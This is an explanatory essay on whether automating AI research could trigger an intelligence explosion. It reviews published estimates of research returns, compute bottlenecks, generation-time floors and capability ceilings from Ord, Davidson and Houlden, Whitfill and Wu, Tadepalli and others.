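Missing data is another kind of limit. Many fields depend on facts that nobody has recorded, or on skills that people can't put into words. An AI system could be brilliant in general and still lack them, because it can't learn them from the material it has. It could collect more data, but only as fast as events in the outside world allow. Sandberg similarly points out that fast decisions aren't necessarily better, because they may rest on little data.

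Shortages of energy and equipment could delay a system that researchers already know how to build. In one of Burtsev's illustrations, the compute needed rises a hundredfold between human-level AI and superintelligence, while the physical supply grows by about a quarter each year. If the supply is eight times the requirement when the software first reaches human level, it never becomes a constraint. If it is twice the requirement, a shortage begins after human-level AI but before superintelligence. If it is three quarters of the requirement, the shortage also delays human-level AI. The hundredfold figure is an assumption, and better algorithms could make it much smaller.

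In the very long run, energy also limits how long exponential growth can last. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in our galaxy, but machines spreading outwards at a constant speed can only reach a volume that grows with the cube of time. That volume doubles each time the elapsed time rises by 26%, so the doubling that starts in year 100 takes 26 years and the one that starts in year 10,000 takes 2,600. This is much slower than exponential growth, but the resources of the solar system alone might allow an enormous increase in intelligence.

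The last ceiling is the limit on what intelligence can achieve. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose some games from a bad enough starting position, and couldn't forecast a chaotic system far ahead. Ord warns that an intelligence explosion could stop long before this limit, perhaps because of a weakness in the system that started it. Two explosions with different starting points could therefore end at different levels. Writers sometimes assume instead that an explosion would reach the limit, and so they treat the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

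### From human pace to machine pace

Putting the floor and the ceiling together, Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion could go through four phases:

0. Human researchers improve AI at a roughly exponential rate.
1. AI systems take over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate rises, so this phase is super-exponential.
2. The generation time reaches its floor. If each generation still improves on the last by the same proportion, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
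3. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

An example with invented numbers shows how the floor changes the outcome. Suppose capability doubles in each generation and the first generation takes 12 months. Each later generation takes 20% less time than the one before, until the time per generation reaches a floor of one month. The table shows capability as a multiple of its starting level.

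| Month | Always 12 months per generation | Shrinking to a one-month floor | Shrinking with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 48 | 16 | 128 | 128 |
| 60 | 32 | 65,536 | Infinite |
| 72 | 64 | 268 million | – |

With a one-month floor on doubling time, capability at month 60 is 65,536 times its starting level instead of infinite, and a year later it is 268 million times that starting level. People living through this might not find it very different from a singularity. With a six-month floor, capability at month 72 would be only about a thousand times its starting level.

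The ceiling determines how long the fast exponential lasts. In this example, generations reach the one-month floor around month 56, when capability is about 4,000 times its starting level. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, capability could double about eight more times, and growth would start to slow before the last doubling. If the ceiling were only a thousand times the starting level, AI would reach it while generations were still getting shorter, and the fast exponential would never begin.

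Ord's assumption of a constant proportional gain in the second phase is also open to question, because a floor on generation time doesn't guarantee it. If each generation improved on the last by a growing percentage, growth would stay super-exponential, as it does when capability is squared every three months. If each generation added the same fixed amount, growth would become linear. Ord calls the proportional case "quite plausible" but gives no evidence for it. His theorem supports the claim that a floor prevents a singularity, but the claim that growth would become exponential also depends on this assumption.

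### What measurements can't settle in advance

If AI systems begin to speed up research, the obvious test for an explosion is whether the elasticity is above 1, meaning that a 1% rise in capability makes progress more than 1% faster. Ord accepts such a measurement as some evidence but warns that it can't confirm an explosion or rule one out. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole curve up to infinity, and a measurement covers only a short stretch of it.

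The elasticity of *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A* is 1 + 1/log *A*, which is 1.1 when *A* is about 22,000. The elasticity of *f*(*A*) = *A*^1.1 is 1.1 at every level. Even a perfectly accurate measurement of elasticity when *A* is about 22,000 couldn't distinguish the two processes, though only the second leads to a singularity. Later measurements could, because the first elasticity falls to 1.07 by the time *A* reaches a million. But real measurements of AI progress are rough, and measurement error could easily hide a difference of 0.03. A future ceiling is just as hard to detect while it is far away.

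Sceptics face the same uncertainty. An elasticity below 1 today doesn't show that AI progress will fade, because the elasticity could rise as AI systems take over more of the research. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't start an intelligence explosion, and he stressed the word "probably".

A critic concerned mainly with consequences might object that it hardly matters whether there is a singularity, and Ord partly agrees. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would still have to absorb a decade of progress every year. Someone planning for the next few years would learn more from the length of each development cycle and the gain it brings than from how the curve behaves at infinity.

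Ord therefore recommends tracking how the elasticity changes, how quickly generation times are falling and how much further they could fall. He suggests governments could require leading AI developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and post-training on problems with checkable answers. Companies should already have most of this data, so it would be easier to collect than a measure of intelligence that everyone accepts.

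## Do measured returns to AI research favour acceleration?

If AI systems did all the research on AI, progress would speed up with *r*, the returns to research, above 1 and slow down with *r* below 1. Nobody has observed this, but *r* also describes how a technology improves with human research. Economists can therefore estimate it from how fast a technology improved in the past and how fast the research behind it grew.

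### How economists estimate *r*

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It is the source of Thorstad's figures for Moore's law, in which each doubling of chip capacity took about 14% more research than the one before. In a fully automated loop, progress would fade only if each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last.

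Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. There is one researcher at first, and doubling efficiency takes two papers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes one and a half times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and all future doublings fit into eight months. The first case has an *r* of 0.63 and the second an *r* of 1.71.

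Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from real data for computer algorithms in general by comparing two growth rates. The median class of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American employment and degrees in computing grew by about 7% a year. At those rates, efficiency doubles every 2.8 years and research effort every 10.2 years, so efficiency doubles about 3.6 times for each doubling of effort, which makes *r* about 3.6. (Eth and Davidson divide 28 by 7 and get 4.) They say the 7% could be off by a percentage point or two. If the true figure were 9%, *r* would be 2.9, and if it were 5%, *r* would be 5.1. They advise taking the estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

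The results vary widely between fields. Moore's law gives an *r* of about 5, but Epoch AI reports that Bloom and colleagues found about 0.32 for the whole American economy. Epoch AI's own replication gave 0.25. At 0.32, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the last.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded in 2026 that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That would make β positive, as it is for chips and for the wider economy, but it doesn't settle whether *r* is above 1.

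### Estimates for software and AI

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed ways to estimate these returns and applied them to software. Their best data came from the chess engine Stockfish. Its developers record how many rating points each new version gains, and the team converted these gains into equivalent increases in computing time. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, giving a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 1.12. This suggests that an automated Stockfish project would probably slow down, although the interval includes values above 1, at which progress would accelerate.

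For four other fields, the team knew only the average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by counting the people who published relevant papers. Each field's estimate therefore combines a single data point with broad starting assumptions. Ho and Whitfill later returned to the question in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports their results for three fields of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also gives the central estimates for language models and computer vision.

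| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.54 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | Includes 1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4; later 1.26 | 0.8 to 2.4; later 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Later 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | Includes 1 |

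Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes 1. Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight than the other early estimates because its data are much better, but language models are closer than chess engines to the systems that might automate AI research.

Counting authors is a crude way to measure effort. As Chan and colleagues point out, a narrow definition of a field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, and a broad one includes people whose work didn't. This skews the estimate of *r* if the number of authors counted grew at a different rate from total effort. For example, if efficiency doubled three times while the number of authors doubled twice, *r* would appear to be 1.5. But if the number of outside contributors grew so much faster that total effort doubled four times, the true value would be 0.75.

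The measures of improvement don't quite match the feedback loop either. The figures for language models and vision measure the compute needed to *train* a model, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much experience a system needs. But the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the compute needed to *run* a model, which research may affect differently.

### What an *r* of 1.4 would mean

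Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three fields to work out how fast progress would accelerate. The averages are a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which give an *r* of about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

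This calculation depends on λ as well as on *r*. A λ above 1 is hard to reconcile with the duplicated work and co-ordination problems of large teams. If λ is instead 0.6, as Forethought assumes, and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of 17 months. It also requires about 20 doublings of efficiency, a millionfold improvement, instead of eight or nine. AI software might reach its limits before then.

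However, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace of progress. If the first fully automated laboratory had the equivalent of millions of researchers, as they expect, that pace might jump at once, before any feedback built up.

### Correcting for a fixed stock of chips

All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so they are probably too high for a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson put *r* at roughly 1 to 4 after adding gains that the field data leave out, such as better post-training. When they adjust for a fixed stock of chips, the range falls to roughly 0.5 to 2.

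In their simulation of a software intelligence explosion, Davidson and Houlden make similar corrections one by one. They start with the computer-vision estimate.

| Correction | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design for | 1.7 |
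| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The first correction assumes that using a doubling of training efficiency to build a better model is worth two doublings of the number of copies. The evidence is indirect. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden choose 2.

That choice has a large effect on the answer. If we keep all their other corrections, a value of 1.7 gives a final *r* of 1.02, almost exactly at the threshold, while 2.5 gives an *r* of 1.5. If better models were worth no more than extra copies, *r* would be 0.6 and progress would fade.

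Davidson and Houlden are uncertain about *r*, so they let it range from 0.4 to 3.6, with equal probability for equal percentage changes. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, so their estimate that progress has a roughly 60% chance of accelerating follows directly from the range they chose. The estimate reflects their judgement about the evidence, and the simulation adds no independent support for it.

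### Simulating a software intelligence explosion

The simulation begins when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on, and people never pause the work to check its safety or understand what has changed. The outcome depends mostly on three uncertain quantities.

The first is how much faster software progress becomes as soon as these systems start work. Davidson and Houlden let this initial speed-up range from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. In one survey, five AI researchers gave answers that imply a speed-up of about 10 times when asked directly, and 28 times when they estimated the separate sources of the gain. Other methods gave estimates of 15 and 21 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

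The second quantity is *r*. (A fourth and less important one, the diminishing returns to parallel labour, affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down.)

The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10²⁸ operations, whereas a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, AI training could become 100 to a million times more efficient before it matched human learning. They also list ways software could do better than the brain. For example, a person studies relevant material for only a small part of the day and dies long before the brain has learned all it could. Multiplying their guesses gives a further gain of 10⁴ to 10¹⁴, which they reduce to 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap. The total is between 6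 and 16 factors of ten. Since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, they count this as 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

In the model, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. Davidson and Houlden ran it many times with different values and got these probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Compressed into one year or less | Compressed into four months or less |
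|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years of progress is roughly the improvement from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from the first ChatGPT to OpenAI's o3. In the model, half of recent progress comes from software and half from compute, so three years of *total* progress equals six years of software progress.

Self-reinforcing acceleration contributes less to these figures than one might expect. With the median values, each doubling of software at first raises the pace of progress by only about 3.5%. If software progress stayed at eight times its recent pace for a year, software would advance by eight years' worth, which counts as four years of total progress. So the initial speed-up alone is enough to compress three years into one. Compressing ten years into one requires either a very large initial speed-up or acceleration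 that lasts.

Davidson and Houlden also modelled a version in which AI takes over research gradually. The chance of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one stayed at about 60%, while the chance for ten years rose to 32%. That version starts earlier, so it assumes a higher *r* (a median of 1.7) and more room for improvement. Adding the time needed to retrain each model barely changed either probability.

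They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. Their least certain assumption is the distance to the limits. The model also leaves out any breakthrough that would change how AI works and any sudden end to progress with current methods, so it probably understates the chance of both very large and very small explosions. Holding compute fixed makes the forecast more cautious, since developers would probably keep buying chips.

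### When thinking can't replace experiments

Better software lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, but those researchers may have to wait to run experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if below 1.

Suppose that thinking and experiments are equally important at first, and that a developer multiplies the amount of thinking by *L* without running any more experiments. In the standard formula, research output is multiplied by

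(½ × *L*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½)^(σ/(σ−1)).

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | A million times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | about 250,000 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula doesn't work when σ is 1 or 0, so those rows use its limiting values. When σ is 0, every idea needs its own experiment, and extra thinking achieves nothing. Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses a σ of 1, where extra thinking always helps. Davidson's forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a σ of 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

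A 30-fold speed-up would still be dramatic. But once extra thinking stopped helping, nothing would offset the rising difficulty of finding further improvements, so growth would slow.

The table also shows why this is hard to settle with ordinary data. σ values of 1 and 0.83 give almost the same result with ten times the thinking, but with a million times the thinking they give speed-ups of 1,000 and 24 respectively.

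### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices for DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. That gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

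The method relies on the fact that compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies can easily use compute in place of researchers, they should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. If they need the two in fixed proportions, the price change should have had little effect on that ratio.

In the first version of the analysis, Whitfill and Wu measured research compute by the number of calculations. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means thinking and compute are strong substitutes.

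The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, an experiment of that size costs a hundred times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which thinking and experiments are perfect complements.

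The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the first result means progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, just as in the simpler growth model. Under the second, progress can keep accelerating only if improvements get *easier* to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu think that is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then already be enough to set off an explosion.

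Neither result is secure. The data don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wage figures are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. The biggest weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption matters most in the second version, where it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. It also puts nearly the same quantity on both sides of that version's equation, which may help explain its close fit to the data.

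When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first version's σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the threshold of 1, so thinking and compute would be mild complements even in the version more favourable to an explosion. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried, but this is true only of the second version, whose σ was near or below zero each time.

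### Ways round the bottleneck

One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments. If that falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the numbers of experiments and researchers grow together, and it no longer matters how easily one can replace the other.

The reply works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same kind. If each new generation of AI has to be tested at nearly full size, the developer will use better algorithms to make the full-size model more capable, so it won't be able to run more of these tests on its chips.

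Researchers might avoid full-size tests by predicting the results from small ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But if people can already do this, the present pace of progress already reflects the benefit. Whitfill and Wu show that a constant ability to learn from small experiments doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, however good that ability is. To get round the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep improving this ability, learning the same thing from a thousandth of the compute, then a ten-thousandth, and so on.

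Better researchers could also waste less compute. They might find bugs before a run begins, stop an experiment as soon as its result is clear, and concentrate on methods such as fine-tuning that need fewer large runs. AI researchers interviewed by the forecasting group behind *AI 2027* guessed that they would progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, according to Davidson and Houlden. That is a fairly weak dependence on compute. If thinking and experiments were equally important and σ were 1, the same cut would slow progress by 68%, or by 50% with λ at 0.6. But these were guesses about a tenfold change, and an input that complements others often looks unimportant until it becomes very scarce.

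Whitfill and Wu's second result, taken literally, is also hard to reconcile with past progress. They assume that the number of full-size experiments stayed constant. If thinking and experiments were perfect complements, hiring more researchers would then have achieved nothing, and efficiency should have grown more slowly as improvements got harder to find. But efficiency kept rising rapidly, so either improvements weren't getting harder to find, the extra researchers did help, or the number of useful experiments grew.

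### Experiments on AI research itself

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials that would measure σ directly. A trial would avoid the main problem with company data, which is that staff, wages and compute all rose together, so nobody can separate their effects.

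Such a trial wouldn't need a million researchers, because only the ratio of thinking to experiments matters in the formula above. An experimenter could keep the team the same and cut its compute. Suppose several similar teams try to make a small language model cheaper to train, and some of them get only a thousandth of the usual compute. Those teams should progress at about 1/32 of the usual speed if σ is 1, and about 1/96 if σ is 0.83. The difference would be much easier to detect than it is with a tenfold cut.

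The trial would still have to show whether findings from small experiments hold for large models. One way would be to test the low-compute teams' improvements at increasing scale. If most still work, Whitfill and Wu's first version is probably closer to the truth. If many fail, as some researchers say promising ideas do, the second probably is.

AI companies could help by publishing data they already have. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. Even if they published only the actual share of compute used for research each year, that figure would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's analysis.

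### Would superintelligent researchers have the same *r*?

For human researchers with growing supplies of compute, *r* in AI software is probably somewhat above 1, though estimates from chess data are slightly below it. For a fixed stock of chips, the best estimates are so close to 1 that a single correction can move them across it. An initial period of acceleration is therefore plausible, and perhaps slightly more likely than not, if researchers don't need ever larger experiments. If they do, a high *r* for thinking alone wouldn't be enough to produce acceleration.

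Superintelligent researchers could do better than these estimates imply. Chan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to replace one genius with any number of mediocre researchers. If so, the estimates understate how much a gain in capability adds to research, because they equate it with adding more people. A superintelligence might also learn much more from each experiment, which could weaken the compute bottleneck in a way that data on human researchers would not show.

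Returns to research could also be lower after superintelligence than the estimates suggest. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have tested the growth model on industries that grew by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would involve growth many times faster. As Trammell argued, λ may fall when the number of researchers becomes enormous. Improvements must also become harder to find as software approaches its limits, and a superintelligence would start closer to those limits than the human researchers whose progress was used to make the estimates.

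## Must AI become more capable, or is it enough that it becomes cheaper to run?

Most estimates of *r* measure how quickly research makes AI more efficient. If efficiency doubles and the stock of chips stays the same, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers, but each is no cleverer than before. Ord therefore argues that growth models of this sort describe an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion.

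Modelling labour has the advantage that nobody has to decide how to measure intelligence. Ord also regards such a model as something of a lower bound. At every point, the AI researchers could try to make their successors more intelligent instead of cheaper, and the best plan presumably includes some of both. An extra option can't make the best plan worse, so real progress should be at least as fast as the model predicts. (The two aren't always easy to separate. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the ability to learn many skills efficiently. On that view, some gains in efficiency are gains in intelligence.)

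But this assumes that AI systems already do all the research. Ord points out that the standard formula, in which labour equals compute times efficiency, leaves people out. If AI systems can't do some of the necessary work, running more of them may not help, and the model could overstate progress.

### Free labour for nine tasks out of ten

Suppose that a laboratory has 100 researchers, and that every project consists of ten tasks that take equal amounts of their time. AI systems then learn to do nine of the tasks at no cost. All 100 people can move to the tenth task, which used to get only ten people's worth of effort, so the laboratory finishes ten times as many projects. After that, doubling the number of people would double the output, but another million AI workers would add nothing, because the output is limited by the one task that people still do, as in Amdahl's law.

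The example assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for slow progress on another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, uses a model with the same structure but allows some substitution between tasks. Tadepalli objects that the standard growth model lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. The standard model implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

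In Tadepalli's model, AI progress helps research in two ways. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work they get done on those tasks per unit of compute. The number of people and the stock of chips stay fixed. If AI systems can do a share α of the tasks and their labour is unlimited, research output can rise to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

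times what people would produce alone. Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, instead of how easily thinking can replace experiments. When σ is 0, the ceiling at 90% of tasks is 10, as in the example. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, it is about 370. The table applies his formulas with σ at 0.61. It gives research output as a multiple of what people would produce alone, for different amounts of AI labour relative to the human staff.

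| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 times the human staff | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 210 | 360 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 960 | 92,000 | 130,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, raising AI labour from a thousand times the human staff to a million times adds almost nothing to output. Extending AI to more tasks doesn't help much either if AI labour is scarce. If AI labour is ten times the human staff, output is about the same whether AI can do 90% or 99% of tasks, because the same AI workers are spread over more tasks. Total output can't exceed what all the workers, human and AI, could do between them.

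### Why both have to improve

For growth to keep accelerating, AI labour and the ceiling set by human tasks must both rise quickly enough. Tadepalli expresses this with two numbers:

- *Efficiency returns* are *r* again, but for the compute needed to run an AI system instead of the compute needed to train one.
- *Capability returns* are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

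An explosion requires both numbers to be above 1. If either is below 1, growth eventually slows, however large the other is. When both are above 1, the smaller one determines how strongly growth accelerates in the long run.

Full automation isn't necessary in this model. People always keep some of the work, but their share can shrink fast enough that the ceiling doesn't limit growth. Forethought's analysis of *r*, by contrast, starts with AI systems that can already do all AI research, so it has no separate condition for capability.

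Tadepalli uses "capability" in an unusually narrow sense. If an AI system gets better at a task it can already do, he counts the improvement as efficiency, because he treats one outstanding piece of work as equivalent to a larger amount of adequate work. He acknowledges that his objection about Radford and the students therefore still applies within each task.

### Estimating the two returns

*The Price of Progress* provides the closest match for efficiency. It estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score by a factor of about 3.2 a year. That figure comes from a small set of open models over about a year and a half, so Tadepalli gives it half the weight and splits the rest equally among three estimates of training efficiency. The weighted average is a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4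 a year, which makes the efficiency returns 1.07.

A different measure of research effort would change this result considerably. If effort also includes experiment compute, it grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year, and the returns fall to 0.8. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, which would give returns above 4. The right measure depends partly on how much the leading laboratories learn from everyone else.

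Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizon. He assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, so people's share of the work is the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon. Using METR tasks that people have timed, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people still did 10% of the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 4% and a second would reduce it to 1.6%.

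The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or about 2.8 doublings a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to growing training compute, and he counts only the software share. That leaves about 1.3 doublings a year, which would cut the human share by roughly two thirds. The ceiling on research would then rise about 20-fold a year, and the capability returns are 3.45.

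The capability returns look comfortably above 1, but there is little data on long tasks. The 60% figure comes from 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes all tasks of more than one hour, the figure falls to about 30%. The test suite's designers chose how many long tasks to include, and a real laboratory might spend much more of its time on projects that last months. Using the 30% figure would lower the capability returns to about 1.4, and setting σ to 0 would lower them by almost as much. Making both changes would lower them to about 0.5, which would prevent an explosion.

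### An explosion in 49% of simulations

To allow for all this uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from ranges based on published evidence.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence and the data are too noisy for a precise probability. The median value of the smaller return is 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold, so a slightly different central estimate for efficiency would change the 49% considerably.

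He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, measured as variance. Learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%, and the rest depends on how efficiency progress combines with those inputs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

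Tadepalli concludes that a government trying to slow AI progress should focus on efficiency. In his model, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% from the central estimate would rule out an explosion, however fast capability improved. But his 95% interval for those returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so nobody could tell from present data whether a 6% reduction would be enough.

### How many weaker workers equal a better one?

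Cunningham and colleagues use a single exponent, γ, for the trade-off between capability and the number of AI workers. Their formula amounts to

effective AI workers = number of copies × e^(γ × ECI),

where ECI is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and every copy costs the same to run. They put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so an extra point on the index is worth 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, which means that 100 copies of the newer model would do the work of 116 to 135 copies of the older one. Over larger gaps, the range becomes very wide. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so one copy of it would be worth somewhere between 11 and 122 copies of the earlier model.

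A developer can use more efficient training to build a better model instead of a cheaper one, and γ determines how much that is worth. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. That is equivalent to about one doubling of the AI workforce if γ is 0.15, and about two if γ is 0.3. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of *r* is below 1 with one doubling and above 1 with two, so by that estimate progress would fade if γ is 0.15 and accelerate if it is 0.3.

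In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, acceleration requires one more point on the index to raise total research effort by at least 15%. They calculate this increase as γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If γ is 0.3, that share has to be just over half. If γ is 0.15, even spending the whole research budget on AI researchers would fall slightly short. They found no data on the current share.

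The estimate of γ is weak. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that they got it by dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. The estimate relies on Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 survey of ways to trade training compute for inference compute. Tadepalli cites the same survey for a less favourable trade-off, in which making a model ten times cheaper to run takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. He is describing only some of the techniques, but that trade-off would put γ at about 0.08 to 0.15.

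A constant γ also means that enough copies of a weak model can always match a strong one, which raises the problem of Radford and the students again. If the old design's cost disadvantage, *g*, keeps growing as problems get harder, the number of weak copies needed to match one strong model grows too. A value of γ measured on easy problems would then understate how much a superintelligence adds on hard ones.

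Lower running costs also create another feedback loop. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues model AI systems that find cheaper ways to run AI, which gives the developer more AI labour to improve its training methods. This loop could push the total above the threshold even if the main loop falls short. But cheaper labour is of little use if additional labour finds nothing new. They think the loop is weak at present because METR found that agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

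### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

In Cunningham and colleagues' model of narrow acceleration, the *broad* capabilities that matter to the economy can lag behind the *narrow* ones that feed the loop if better algorithms improve broad capabilities less and less. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.1, just above the threshold of 1, but every 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency weakens the link to broad capabilities by 0.2%. The corresponding strength for broad capabilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so their growth rate falls even while algorithms improve faster and faster.

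Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even a narrow acceleration might cover most work with easily checked results, including much of mathematics and programming. They think AI systems might remain worse than human researchers at finding major breakthroughs, or at abilities that are harder to define, such as "vision" and "taste". But the gap could close suddenly. An AI system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while in use, which would help with almost everything.

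Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back. Tadepalli's model can also produce them. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, raising AI labour from ten to a thousand times the human staff multiplies research output by about 19, but another thousandfold increase less than doubles it. Anyone measuring progress during the first increase would find real acceleration, but it would last only if AI also kept taking over the remaining tasks.

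### Where the three papers conflict

Ord's lower bound holds only if AI systems can do every necessary research task. While some tasks still need people, Tadepalli's ceiling applies, and a model in which AI supplies all the labour can be too optimistic, even though it leaves out all gains in intelligence.

They also differ on what acceleration leads to. In Tadepalli's model, any self-sustaining acceleration ends in a singularity, because each improvement speeds up research immediately and the long-run relationships are power laws. Ord's theorem rules out a singularity if there is a minimum time between generations. The 49% is therefore better read as a result about acceleration than about a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues also leave out this delay between generations, but they don't assume that an acceleration will last.

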